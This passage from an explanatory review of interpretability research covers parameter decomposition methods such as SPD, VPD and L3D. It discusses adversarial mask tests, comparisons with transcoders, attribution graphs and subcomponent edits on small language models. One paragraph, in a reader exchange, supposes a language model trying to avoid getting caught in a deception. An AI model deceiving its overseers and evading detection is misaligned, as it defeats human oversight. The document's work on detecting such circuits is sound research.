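| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means, roughly, that tokens the original model would choose become 2.3 times less likely. This is clearly worse than the 0.24 that random masks gave at the end of training, but the model can still write text that makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than one that guesses at random, even though the search has altered only parts that are supposed to be unused.

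Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network that runs circuits in superposition receives a little noise from each inactive circuit. This noise normally averages out, but a search can keep the circuits whose noise is positive and remove the others. If 1,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, removing only the negative ones can shift a score by about 5. Counting all 1,000 circuits as used would avoid this, but the description would no longer be short.

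Testing the same mask on many inputs distinguishes harmless noise from a real flaw. If the contributions were noise, the 1,000 signs would be different on another input, so the mask that shifted the score by 5 would typically shift it by about 0.2. If the contributions were part of a real cancellation, the signs and the damage would stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used the same sources for all 128 texts.

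The argument is sound, but it isn't enough to dismiss the figures in the table. The divergence of 25.3 is an average over the whole batch, from a test designed to make it hard to exploit noise in single texts. But the search could adjust at least 38,912 sources, one for each subcomponent, so it may still have fitted the noise in these particular texts. Applying the same masks to new texts would help separate the two explanations. If the damage persisted, the flaw would be in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

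There is also no principled threshold for how much robustness is enough. The number of steps is not a natural unit, because how much a given number of steps achieves depends on their size and the quality of the search. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive, and a better one might do in 20 steps what theirs does in 160. A low divergence after 20 steps therefore shows only that the worst masks are not easy to find.

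Bushnaq and colleagues propose treating a decomposition as robust enough if it withstands the removals that people would actually want to make on the inputs they care about. Whether a decomposition meets this standard depends on its use. Removing one topic from a model involves only a few masks, and an occasional failure on an unrelated input might be tolerable. Combining explanations of thousands of inputs into an account of the whole model involves far more masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

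One of their suggestions for a better search would address this more directly by concentrating on masks built from the subcomponents that other inputs in the same batch use. These masks are close to the ones that arise when researchers merge explanations, so the resulting error would better indicate whether explanations can be combined than the worst-case error over all possible masks.

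## A language model decomposed, compared with transcoders

The toy networks that APD and SPD decomposed had no attention layers and processed no text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers and tried it on a toy model and on GPT-2 small. In SPD, the networks that predict causal importance use only the activations at one token position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they would give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for the next word. Christensen and Smith first added a small attention layer to these networks so that the predictions could depend on the other tokens.

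### Induction and two facts about athletes

The toy model performs induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Each sequence has 64 tokens. A special marker token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the correct answer is the token that came after the first marker. A transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs solves this in two steps:

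- In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker and picks up the information that it follows one.
- In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each query, key and value matrix. In the end it used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, the second layer's value matrix. Nearly all of these are active only at the positions where the two steps need them. Christensen and Smith think the sixth matrix needs more because it has to pass on which of 128 possible tokens was found, and a rank-one subcomponent can pass on only a single number. The decomposition changed where the first layer attends, probably because most positions use no query subcomponent there, and a head without queries spreads its attention evenly. This does no harm here because the task scores only the last token.

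The decomposition of GPT-2 small used just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP, two subcomponents were used only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on a set of 100 other facts. The suppression affected recall only from athlete to sport, since the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

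A decomposition trained on only two sentences can match GPT-2's output without recovering its mechanisms. The sentences use a small part of the model, so training can build new mechanisms in the rest, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that simply output "golf". Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random selection of layers at each step, so that no shortcut could depend on the other layers being masked too. They could still judge the result only by ablations, and they used random masks, which can miss damage that a deliberate search would find.

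### Twenty-four matrices

Braun and colleagues then used VPD on all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model, using varied text instead of two sentences. They had trained the model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, 9,728 for each of the four pairs of attention and MLP layers. In the table, a subcomponent is live if its average causal importance is above one millionth.

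| Pair of layers | Live subcomponents | In use per token position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

SVD would split the same matrices into at most 18,432 pieces. VPD had room for twice as many subcomponents, but only about a quarter of them stayed live, or roughly half the SVD maximum. At any one position, the model uses about 2% of the live subcomponents, or 205. Each rank-one subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 205 of them amount to between 1% and 3% of the numbers in the original matrices.

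### How much of the model's performance survives

If the subcomponents in use account for the model's predictions, the model should predict text about as well without the others. The table gives the loss under different masks. In every row except the first, the researchers left out the remainder, the small part of each matrix that the subcomponents do not cover.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
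|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column expresses each loss as a share of the original model's training. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly towards the end, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so a masked version with that loss recovers 11.8% of the compute. Leaving out the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, but the original model took the last 17.6% of its training to lower its loss by that much.

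The damage looks milder when measured by the model's predictions. The original model gives the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 15, which drops to 1 in 19 when only the subcomponents with importance above 0 are kept. Braun and colleagues also found that most of the text generated by the masked models resembles the original's.

Random masks give the best result of the masked versions, but that result is the least informative about the 205 subcomponents. Random masks leave on average half of each unused subcomponent in place, which evidently improves the result. The 11.8% figure corresponds to the count of 205, because both refer to subcomponents with an importance above 0.

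Few researchers report this measure. Braun and colleagues found one other case, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered about as much while masking every layer. But the two models differ enormously in size, and their training may have stopped at very different points on their loss curves, so the percentages are only loosely comparable.

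### Transcoders on the same model

For a direct comparison, Braun and colleagues used their own model to train per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents also write to later layers. Both kinds kept only the strongest activations in each batch, with a fixed average number per token position. The researchers replaced all four MLPs with transcoders at once and measured how much the loss rose.

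A fair comparison also requires a common way to count active parts, and there isn't an obvious one. An MLP has two matrices, so VPD needs subcomponents in both to do what one transcoder does alone. A per-layer latent has one reading and one writing vector, or 1,536 numbers in total. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, and so does a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers. Braun and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

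- active latents per transcoder, or active subcomponents per matrix;
- everything that contributes to one MLP's output, which adds up VPD's two matrices and counts a cross-layer latent in each layer it writes to;
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active parts, whichever way they counted.

This result partly reflects how each method was trained. VPD is trained to match the original model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP's activations, including details that never affect the final output. VPD's importance network can also use information from every layer and from later tokens, whereas a transcoder selects its latents using only the input to one MLP. The three counts don't adjust for this difference in available information.

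### The same objective for both

Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second set of transcoders to preserve the final output, as VPD does. Each transcoder can take its input from the original model's residual stream, or from the stream as earlier transcoders have left it, including their errors. Another option is to replace only one MLP at a time. Transcoders that imitated each MLP perfectly would perform about equally well in all three conditions.

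The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders. VPD's figures are for subcomponents with an importance above 0.

| Decomposition | Tested as trained | Tested in another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
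| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When both methods are trained with the same objective, VPD no longer outperforms transcoders. Transcoders often do better when tested under the conditions they were trained in, and when only one MLP is replaced, they degrade the model about half as much as VPD does. But most of them fail badly under other conditions. An increase of 2.9 nats in cross-entropy loss makes the correct token about 18 times less likely. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

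Braun and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation, in which a transcoder learns to offset other transcoders' errors as well as to imitate its MLP. For example, if the first transcoder's output is always a little too small, the next one can learn to make up the difference so that the final output is right. If it then receives the original stream, which needs no correction, it overshoots. VPD's masks vary so much during training that its subcomponents can't learn to compensate for any particular pattern of errors, and their outputs still pass through the model's own nonlinearities.

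In VPD's results, masking only the MLPs raised the loss by at least 0.32, but masking all 24 matrices at the same threshold raised it by just 0.23 in the earlier test. The two tests must differ in some other respect, so small gaps between VPD and the transcoders are weak evidence of a real difference. The failures in mismatched conditions are far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

In this comparison, transcoders trained on activations approximate each layer but preserve the model's output less well than VPD. Transcoders trained on the output can preserve it better than VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. That advantage is less useful for understanding how the original model computes its output.

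### Spotting the intruder

A part that accounts for the output may still make no sense to people. Braun and colleagues tested this with intruder detection, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a latent or subcomponent and must pick out the one added text that does not. The task is easier when the other texts share a clearer theme. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

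The test requires a definition of "active". One candidate is how strongly the incoming activations x point along a subcomponent's reading direction v, scaled by the length of its writing vector u:

a = ‖u‖ (v · x)

A subcomponent's response can be large even when later layers cancel its effect, and superposition makes such responses common. The researchers used causal importance instead, because it predicts whether the subcomponent affects the output.

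VPD scored much worse when every importance above zero was counted than when values below 0.1 were ignored. With the higher threshold, its subcomponents did about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. One subcomponent is used on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another in the titles and introductions of scientific papers.

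The threshold is defensible, because dropping the subcomponents with an importance below 0.1 raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Because of the threshold, though, the scores show only that a subcomponent's main uses tend to have a common theme, and its many faint uses may not. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in neurons when they compared a neuron's strongest activations with its wider range.

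### More capacity, same number of pieces

Unlike transcoders, VPD should not split features when it has room for more subcomponents, because idle copies of a mechanism would spoil the output. To test this, Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). They then counted those in use at least once in a million tokens, a different standard from the one behind the figure of 9,972. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000. The loss and the number in use per position also stayed about the same. By contrast, when the researchers enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all the new latents came into use.

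This is the strongest experimental result in favour of VPD, and it addresses a doubt left by the toy models, where the researchers knew how many pieces to expect. They report the same behaviour in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller one trained on simple stories.

New latents could represent features that the smaller transcoder had missed, so Braun and colleagues compared writing directions between the small and large dictionaries, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of the smaller one's latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

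The second percentage is less impressive than it looks, because a subcomponent can only have two matches if it has at least one, and different VPD runs often find different subcomponents. The researchers measured this by running each method twice from different random starting points, finding the most similar piece in the second run for every piece in the first, and averaging the similarities.

| Vectors or matrices compared | Average best similarity |
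|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the output | 0.35 |

VPD's directions agree far better between runs than those of untrained subcomponents, which score about 0.13. But the writing directions average 0.48, and many in one run have no counterpart above 0.5 in the other. The 2.7% figure could therefore be low partly because many directions have no match, and the flat count is much better evidence against splitting.

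The number of subcomponents is thus more stable between runs than their identity. Ordinary transcoders are clearly more consistent than VPD, while transcoders trained on the output are slightly less so. Braun and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. Networks can perform equally well with many different settings of their weights, and there may also be many equally faithful ways to split one setting into mechanisms. If so, a language model has no unique set of mechanisms, unlike the pentagon network. Poor optimisation would also produce disagreement between runs, and we can't tell from the similarities alone which explanation is right.

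### Ready for larger models?

When they announced the paper, Braun and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". In support of this claim, VPD handled natural text and attention layers, and it does not depend on a particular architecture. It was also a large step up from toy networks with a few dozen neurons, and the flat count of subcomponents suggests that researchers need not know the right number in advance.

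But the model is small even by 2019 standards, when OpenAI released GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters. The largest language models have at least 35,000 times as many weights as the 28 million that VPD decomposed. Even this run covered about 13 billion token positions, and each step required several passes through the model as well as running the far larger importance network. The paper is more cautious than the announcement. It lists more efficient computation, better searches for damaging masks and better importance networks as improvements that would help with larger models, and predicts that new problems will appear.

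Lost performance may be a harder obstacle than cost. The subcomponents in use only match the loss of a model trained with about 12% of the original compute. A frontier model decomposed equally well might lack many of the abilities that safety researchers want to understand. Keeping more subcomponents would recover more performance but make the explanations longer, and nobody has yet shown how this trade-off changes with model size.

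Follow-up work from Goodfire has used the same model. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later post about adjusting the model through its subcomponents, says that the model "is tiny and ultimately sucks at almost everything". A commenter on the post asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have worked as well. The developer replied that the comparison would be hard to set up, because an autoencoder's directions are not directions in weight space.

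The day after Braun and colleagues published their results in May 2026, a pseudonymous blogger reported a much more ambitious use of VPD. *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes applying it to a model with 13 billion parameters to find out which stage of training had produced a behaviour. A run completed that quickly was probably less thorough than the original, so it is weak evidence that the method works at this size.

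Another reader questioned the assumption that each circuit matters on only a few tokens. The reader argued that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a model's attempts to avoid getting caught in a deception, might be in use much of the time. One of VPD's developers answered that the method can find such circuits, and had found a pair of attention subcomponents in use on almost every token. Separating several such circuits in the same layer is harder. In theory, training should separate them as long as they are not always in use together, but the developer did not know how well this works in practice.

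## Tracing circuits through weight components and editing them

To explain the model's predictions, researchers have to identify its subcomponents and work out how they affect one another, both within an attention layer and from one layer to the next. Braun and colleagues traced these effects for three attention behaviours and a few short prompts, then changed the model by rewriting one subcomponent by hand.

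### Attention as a sum over pairs

Because VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, a head's attention score for an earlier position, the dot product of a query and a key, multiplies out into a sum with one term for every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′:

score = Σ (v_c · x) × (u_c · R u_c′) × (v_c′ · x′)

Here x is the layer's input at the current position and x′ is its input at the earlier one. The first factor is the query subcomponent's response to the current token, and the last is the key subcomponent's response to the earlier token. The middle factor is the overlap between the two subcomponents' writing directions within one head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model accounts for word order.

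Suppose the two responses are 2 and 3, and the writing directions overlap by 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another. The pair then adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's. VPD stacks the heads' matrices before decomposing them, so each subcomponent can write to all the heads, and one pair can affect several heads' scores.

The second of the model's four attention layers has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 query-key pairs. One of these pairs accounts for the layer's tendency to attend to the token just before the current one. Most language models have a head that specialises in this. In this layer, the strongest head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend to it.

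The query subcomponent in this pair is active at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so their activity depends little on the text's content. In several heads, the rotation makes their overlap large for nearby positions and weak or negative for distant ones.

Large weights in several heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation, so Braun and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other had no visible effect. Subtracting just this pair's term from the attention scores also destroyed this attention. The heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, which might let the layer carry forward more information than one head could, but the evidence for this is weak.

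The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is in use on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The two overlap most at longer distances, and together they draw attention back to the last boundary in the text. In a third behaviour, one query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only after "it", "there" or "here", because only those words activate a key subcomponent that matches it. The match is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

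### Why attention is hard for activation-based methods

A transcoder reads and writes at a single token position, so its features can affect other positions only through the model's attention layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread) introduced attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. These graphs treat each head's attention pattern as fixed, so they show what information a head moved but don't explain why it attended where it did.

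*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a text about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but did not show how the model found that token among all the others. Kamath and colleagues say that such omissions made the graphs useless for many prompts.

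To fix this, they multiply out the attention score much as VPD does, but with features from sparse autoencoders instead of weight subcomponents. In the Aunt Sally example, one of the features that drew attention to "Sally" represents names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed it in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. But the method required replacing the transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream, so the edges that pass through MLPs were no longer linear and might hold only for one prompt. Like VPD's sum over pairs, it also explains each position's score separately, even though softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others.

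Individual attention heads are also poor units for tracing circuits. In the informal update *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also tried to imitate an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads, but could not get it to train well. Most of their other methods took the attention patterns from the original model, so those methods could not explain how the patterns form. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) likewise say that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and propose splitting the shared query-key space into low-rank parts.

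VPD needs no special design for attention because it treats the query and key matrices like any others. But so far the detailed evidence comes mainly from one attention layer in one small model.

### Measuring direct influence

To trace a prediction through the whole model, Braun and colleagues draw an attribution graph whose nodes are subcomponents at particular token positions. The strength of the edge from a source c′ to a target c is

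attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′

where a is a subcomponent's activation, the dot product of its reading direction with the matrix's input. The formula has three factors:

- The derivative measures how fast the target's activation changes when the source's activation changes. The asterisk means that the calculation stops gradients at every other subcomponent, so it counts only direct effects.
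- The source's activation turns this sensitivity into an estimate of the source's total contribution.
- The source's causal importance, g, removes edges from subcomponents that respond to the input but do not matter for the output.

For example, suppose A has an activation of 2, B's activation is 3 times A's, and C's activation is A's plus half of B's. B is then 6 and C is 5. The ordinary derivative of C with respect to A is 2.5, because it includes the route through B. With the gradient stopped at B, the derivative is 1. If both sources have an importance of 1, the edge from A to C is 2 and the edge from B to C is 3, which add up to C's activation. With ordinary derivatives, the edge from A would be 5, and the graph would include the route through B twice.

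Even a short prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents, most of which have nothing to do with the prediction under study. Braun and colleagues therefore leave the subcomponents as they are and optimise a new set of importances for one prompt. The aim is to keep the probability of one chosen token high while using as few subcomponents as possible. They do this in two ways:

- With an adversary, the chosen token must stay probable under random masks and under masks that a search selects to do damage. The search can adjust only subcomponents that the full decomposition already counts as used on the prompt. The others receive random masks, so that the search cannot exploit noise from thousands of inactive subcomponents.
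- Without an adversary, the importances themselves serve as the masks, so the chosen token only has to be probable when everything outside the graph is gone.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with an adversary leaves a graph of 150 subcomponents, in which the two strongest influences on "her" belong to different pathways:

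- **From "princess":** Two subcomponents in the first MLP respond to the word. One of them is in use on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. A value subcomponent in the last attention layer picks up the signal, and an output subcomponent writes it at the position of "lost", where it raises the score of "her". The query and key involved are in use almost everywhere, so the information moves by generic previous-token behaviour.
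- **From "lost":** Subcomponents in the first MLP respond to the verb and activate two subcomponents in the third MLP, which raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it. The first of these two depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second.

Removing the output subcomponent in the "princess" pathway from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". This supports the interpretation, since the model still predicts a pronoun but with the wrong gender.

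Pruning without an adversary leaves only six subcomponents, which almost exactly match the strongest ones in these two pathways. The table gives the probability of "her" under different masks.

| Masks | Graph of 150 | Graph of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph does well by the usual standard. It is easy to read and assigns "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. It also generalises, since the same six subcomponents predict "her" after "The lady lost". But a four-step search can find masks for the other subcomponents that reduce the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks did no better, leaving 14 subcomponents and a probability that also fell below 0.0005.

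The high probabilities indicate that something is missing, because an accurate copy of the model would give "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning selects for a high probability of "her", so it tends to remove whatever supports other words. Braun and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but cannot suppress pathways that predict something else. The larger graph reaches 1.000 for the same reason, and its fall to 0.443 under attack shows that it is also incomplete.

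The small graph also contains no query or key subcomponents, so the last attention layer attends equally to all the tokens so far. The signal from "princess" still arrives, but the graph omits the mechanism the model uses to fetch it. The pronoun circuit that Drori pruned from a weight-sparse model also lacked this mechanism.

The matching prompt "The prince lost his crown" gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Both graphs contain the pathway from the verb, but the prince graph lacks the one for femaleness. Pruning without an adversary again left six subcomponents, and the four that start from "prince" are active in both male and female contexts. When Braun and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something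 counteracts them.

### Consequences for other circuit-finding methods

Braun and colleagues expect small, misleading graphs whenever researchers select part of a network by masking the rest without an adversary. When they announced the paper, they wrote that this "casts some doubt" on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

However, they did not attack circuits published by other researchers. Their direct evidence comes from three small graphs from one model, and the adversary for each graph used only one prompt, so it could tune its masks to the noise on that prompt. Limiting the search to subcomponents already in use reduces this problem but may not remove it.

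How to interpret the failure also depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. The six subcomponents produce "her" when they are the only ones left, so the graph correctly shows what is sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't include everything that affects it. Many other methods replace activations with averages or with values from other inputs, and these replacements may never resemble the combinations an adversary finds. A circuit that fails under attack could therefore still describe the model well under ordinary conditions.

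Other research gives independent reasons for doubt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews tests in which many published circuits failed strict checks of whether their parts are sufficient and necessary, and in which small changes to the ablation method strongly affected the scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits from 1,680 runs of four automated methods on 14 tasks. The usual faithfulness score was sometimes higher for the circuit that performed worse on new examples, even when both circuits had the same size and came from the same method. Gao and colleagues concede that the circuits in their weight-sparse models are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

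Small sufficient subnetworks have also been found without VPD. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most probable end of the output distribution. But a robust circuit need not be 25 times larger than a fragile one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuits in image networks that are proven to withstand replacing the rest of the network with any values in a chosen range. These circuits were about as large as the much less robust ones found by setting the rest of the network to zero or to its average.

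### Closing an angle bracket

The bracket example provides a check that doesn't depend on an adversary. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning leaves 158 subcomponents when an adversary is used and 14 when it isn't. In the 158-subcomponent graph, the second attention layer carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". This information also helps trigger a query for an opening bracket in the third attention layer, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

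Braun and colleagues removed the graph's output subcomponents for the second attention layer at the position of "v". In the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the larger graph under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. But with the importances as masks, it stayed at about 1. Masking without an adversary would have suggested that this layer doesn't matter, but an ordinary ablation of the complete model shows that it does. This is stronger evidence than the princess example that masking without an adversary can mislead.

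Two subcomponents in the third and fourth MLPs have the strongest positive influence on ">". Removing both lowers its probability to 0.046, and the model predicts other delimiters instead, such as a round bracket. It evidently still detects that a delimiter is open, but no longer which kind. None of the queries in the graph seemed to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might predict ">" immediately after "u". It does rank ">" first there, but with a probability of only 0.119.

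### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Braun and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP's down matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They rewrote one of them so that the model would continue with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

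The edit keeps the subcomponent's reading direction v and replaces its writing direction u:

W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ

Here e is the unembedding direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting uvᵀ removes the old subcomponent, and subtracting αevᵀ inserts the new one. The new one is subtracted rather than added because the subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. If the activation is −2 and α is 3, the new subcomponent adds 6e to the stream, which raises the score of "o".

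For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the same weight matrix. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a low-rank matrix to add to them. They used either 10 or 947 training examples, each containing an emoticon and the 20 tokens on each side of it. Training rewarded predicting "o" and penalised changes to the model's other predictions in each example.

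They then compared how much each method disturbed other predictions for a given probability of "o". Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions less than the hand edit did in the text around emoticons, which they were trained on, but more in general text. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed predictions less than the hand edit did in both kinds of text.

Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and they did not try to prevent the new writing direction from disturbing the next layer. The experiment shows that some subcomponents are specific enough to edit, but it does not show how many are.

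A later experiment on the same model, described in *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, made an even smaller change. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The experiment trained only one number, the scale of a value subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. Trained on four German tokens, it raised the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, the same as guessing uniformly among all tokens, and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. Adapters throughout the model needed 32 German tokens to do as well.

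The developer had accidentally set up training to protect only English. The adapters often ruined French, Spanish and Italian, while the single-number edit spared French and Spanish but still damaged Italian. A closer look suggested that the subcomponent it changed was not specific to German. An earlier version of the edit rescaled 16 subcomponents and also harmed other languages. Most of those subcomponents had labels that referred to foreign languages in general, which explained the harm.

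The comparison of training data makes the edit look better than it should, because VPD had already processed plenty of German text when it found the subcomponent. The developer calls this cheating in a sense. But the labels revealed a mistake in the experiment and how to fix it, which the adapters' weights could not have done.

### Influence on one prompt is not an algorithm

An attribution graph records how strongly each subcomponent influenced others on one prompt. It does not contain the functions that turn one activation into the next, so the graph alone is not enough to compute the output, even for that prompt.

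For example, suppose a target's activation is the sum of two sources, p + q, in one network and ReLU(p + q − 1) in another. The second acts as an AND when p and q are each 0 or 1. When both sources are 1, the derivative with respect to each is 1 in both networks, so both graphs have two edges of strength 1. When p is 1 and q is 0, the sum is 1 and the AND is 0, so a graph computed on the first input cannot be used to predict the activation on the second. On the first input, the AND's edges also add up to 2, although its activation is 1. The edges also have the same weakness as APD's gradient estimates, especially where they pass through attention.

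Braun and colleagues want to replace these graphs with computational graphs that include the functions and could run as programs. Some steps should be easy, because the inputs to query, key, value and MLP up matrices are, apart from a rescaling, nearly linear combinations of what earlier subcomponents wrote. Steps that pass through MLP neurons or attention patterns are hard, because the effect of one subcomponent can depend on many others.

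There is some reason to hope that these interactions are manageable. Interactions between circuits that do unrelated jobs, such as locating the Eiffel Tower and adding months, would cause errors, so training should discourage them. Braun and colleagues roughly measured interactions by checking how often two subcomponents of an up matrix strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first MLP, most pairs interacted very little. Many of the strong interactions were between subcomponents that their clustering procedure had already grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The second MLP had many more strong interactions, which they think may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly. The measurement doesn't show how much any interaction affects the model's output.

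## Decompositions built on gradients or on activation features

APD, SPD and VPD all look for components that add up to the network's weights, and all check them by running the network with some components removed. These checks take many passes through the whole network, so decomposing a large model requires a lot of compute. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) and activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) don't require components to add up to the weights and don't use these checks. L3D looks for structure in gradients, while ASPD ties each piece of a weight matrix to an activation feature. Targeted parameter decomposition, a variant of VPD, keeps the checks but uses less compute because it decomposes only the part of a network that a chosen task uses.

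### Rebuilding gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (L3D), look for directions in parameter space along which a small change to the weights strongly affects the network's output on some inputs and hardly affects it on others. They measure the effect as a change in the difference between the network's output and a reference output. The reference is the output for another randomly chosen input, so it is at least an output the network really produces. They can't use the original output as the reference because the difference would be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

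Training repeats five steps:

1. Pair each input in a batch with a random second input, and compute the gradient of the difference between their outputs with respect to the weights, holding the second output fixed.
2. Multiply each gradient by a matrix V_in, which gives one number per direction.
3. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a second matrix, V_out, whose columns are the directions, to rebuild the gradients.
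5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error.

The error is

‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where ∇D is the gradient and Λ keeps the chosen numbers. This is much like a sparse autoencoder, but for gradients instead of activations. Each direction has a low rank in every weight matrix, so it takes little memory. L3D also needs only one backward pass per pair of inputs, compared with APD's one per output, because the difference between two outputs is a single number.

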